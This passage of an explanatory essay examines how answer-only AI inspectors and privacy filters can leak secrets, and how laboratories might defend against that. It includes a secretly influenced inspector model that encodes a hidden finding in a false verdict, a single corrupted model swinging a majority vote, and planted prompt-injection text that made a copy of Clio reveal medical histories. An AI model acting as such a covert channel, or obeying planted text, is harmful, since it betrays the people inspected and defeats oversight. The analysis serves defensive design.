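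A fixed schedule does not help with crashes, because a machine that has stopped cannot send an answer. The filter could report every internal error as "not compliant", which would remove one visible outcome but turn ordinary bugs into accusations. It may be better to agree on a budget for faults, which Cankaya's sealed room would also need. Suppose the two laboratories hold 52 weekly inspections and allow at most two to fail. The number of different records the year could produce is

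2⁵² + (52 × 2⁵¹) + (1,326 × 2⁵⁰) ≈ 2⁶⁰·⁵

The three terms are the numbers of possible year-long records with no failures, one failure and two failures. The answers can therefore reveal at most about 60.5 bits in a year, compared with 52 if no run ever failed and 82.4 if any number of runs could fail. A third failure would stop the inspections until the two sides had found the cause.

The signature on the answer can also leak information, as American cryptographers discovered while preparing for an arms control agreement. Ross Anderson describes the case in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*. Under President Carter, the United States proposed moving 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos so that the Soviet Union could not destroy them all in a first strike. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send one signed bit reporting whether the silo held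 a missile, so Moscow could count the missiles without learning where they were.

Some signature methods use a random number, so the same message has many valid signatures. A sensor could have chosen among them to hide extra information, and ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify one silo among 1,000. The United States never used the scheme. To prevent such leaks, inspection software should sign its answers with a method that gives the signer no choice of signature. It should also complete its attestation before it receives any secrets, so that nothing in the attestation can depend on them.

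### A verdict with a second meaning

A one-bit limit restricts how much the inspector reveals, but that bit can still carry a secret unrelated to compliance. Suppose the inspecting party is a rival of the laboratory and has secretly influenced the model's training. The model judges the logs as intended unless they show that the laboratory uses a certain training technique, in which case it answers "not compliant". The laboratory appeals and clears its name, but the rival has learned that it uses the technique. To everyone else, this would look like an ordinary false alarm. Frequent false alarms would make such a leak harder to notice, which is a drawback of using a very sensitive classifier and relying on appeals to correct its mistakes.

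One proposed defence is a majority vote. Five auditing companies from five countries would each supply a model, and the filter would release only the verdict that at least three of the models supported. An attacker would need to corrupt three models to control every answer.

A single corrupted model could still decide the result whenever the other four split evenly. If each honest model is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this happens in about 5% of runs. In a borderline case, where each honest model is equally likely to go either way, it happens 37.5% of the time. The vote therefore works much better for clear questions than for vague ones. Models trained on similar data also tend to make similar mistakes, so the real protection is probably weaker than calculated here. The filter also has to hide the vote count, because revealing whether a vote was 5–0 or 3–2 would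 give away extra information.

If there are no secret tests, the inspected laboratory can protect itself further by running the same models on its own copy of the committed logs. It would then know the verdict in advance and could investigate any accusation that made no sense.

If the inspecting party can plant a prompt injection in the logs, for instance in a customer's message, it may not need to corrupt a model. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used planted text to make a local copy of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its models, reveal the medical history in up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted. Clio uses a language model to check its summaries for private details, but that check missed major leaks. This is good evidence for relying on a fixed limit rather than a model's judgement of what is safe to release. A one-bit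 filter would keep a patient's history from coming out in a single run, though planted text could still change the verdict.

### Google's noisy totals

The closest thing to an answer-only inspector in everyday use is probably a Google system that studies how people use the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. Google wanted to know what people record, such as reminders or business meetings, without letting its staff read the transcripts. Lagzdin and Ramage announced the system in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* on 30 October 2025.

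It works as follows.

1. The phone of a user who has agreed to help improve the app encrypts a transcript and uploads it, along with a list of the processing steps it permits.

2. A key service in an enclave releases the decryption key only to other enclaves that run those steps. The phone has already checked that the key service's software appears in a public log.

3. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, reads the transcript inside an AMD SEV-SNP enclave and assigns it to a topic. The software then resets the model's state, so nothing carries over to the next transcript. This meets the condition of statelessness that Shumailov and colleagues set for a trusted model.

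4. Ordinary code adds up the topics, adds random noise to the totals and releases only the noisy totals to Google.

The noise provides differential privacy, which NIST describes as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. It requires that the results be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. For every possible set of results,

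P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy. The other parameter, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for rare exceptions.

Lagzdin and Ramage give ε = 1 for the published Recorder figures. Ignoring δ, this means one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular user recorded business meetings could become at most 73% sure after seeing the totals.

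The guarantee does not depend on the model or the question, because the noise is added after the model runs. Google's analysts can therefore change the prompt freely, and even a question designed to expose one user would not do so. The noise also protects against an operator who surrounds one real user with invented ones and subtracts them from the total. Cheu and colleagues note that a minimum group size does not prevent this attack, because invented users count towards the minimum. The monitoring prototype's minimum of three has the same weakness if either party can add false conversations.

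Lagzdin and Ramage describe the published guarantee as applying to each user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload. If one phone contributed two uploads to the same totals, the protection for its owner could weaken to ε = 2, which allows a factor of 7.4. The privacy loss from repeated releases adds up in the same way, so the key service also limits how many times the system can use each upload.

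The system also relies on the enclave to keep the transcripts secret before the noise is added. Cheu and colleagues assume that Google and the chipmaker do not collude, and say that the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs and their memory accesses could still leak information. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding such leaks. They describe a newer Google system that adds up encrypted data from phones without decrypting any individual's contribution, even inside an enclave. This is safer, but it is designed to compute totals, and a language model on a server still needs the decrypted text.

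The Recorder system is also small by the standards of an AI inspection. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that it ran only on CPUs and processed up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Speed and memory limits made models with more than 20 billion parameters difficult to use, although Google plans to add GPUs and its own AI chips.

### Why noise does not suit a verdict

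Noise barely reduces the accuracy of Google's totals because they are large. In the simplest method, each person adds at most one to a total, and with ε = 1 the noise has less than a 1% chance of changing that total by more than five. An error of five is only 0.05% of a total of 10,000.

A verdict on one laboratory can't be protected by combining that laboratory's data with data from others. To give a yes-or-no verdict the same protection, the inspector would have to report the truth only 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A verdict that was right 99% of the time would need ε of about 4.6, which allows one answer to be 99 times as likely as the other and gives the laboratory very little privacy. Taking the majority of nine noisy verdicts would raise the accuracy to about 93%, but ε could then reach 9.

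The inspector could use noise to hide each record rather than the laboratory as a whole. This would work for a question about many records, such as what share of conversations concerned cyberattacks, and it would protect the customers who took part in those conversations. But it would fail if the violation were a single forbidden training run, because differential privacy is meant to hide the presence of any one record. To detect such a run, the two laboratories would need an exact answer and a strict limit on how often the inspector could give one.
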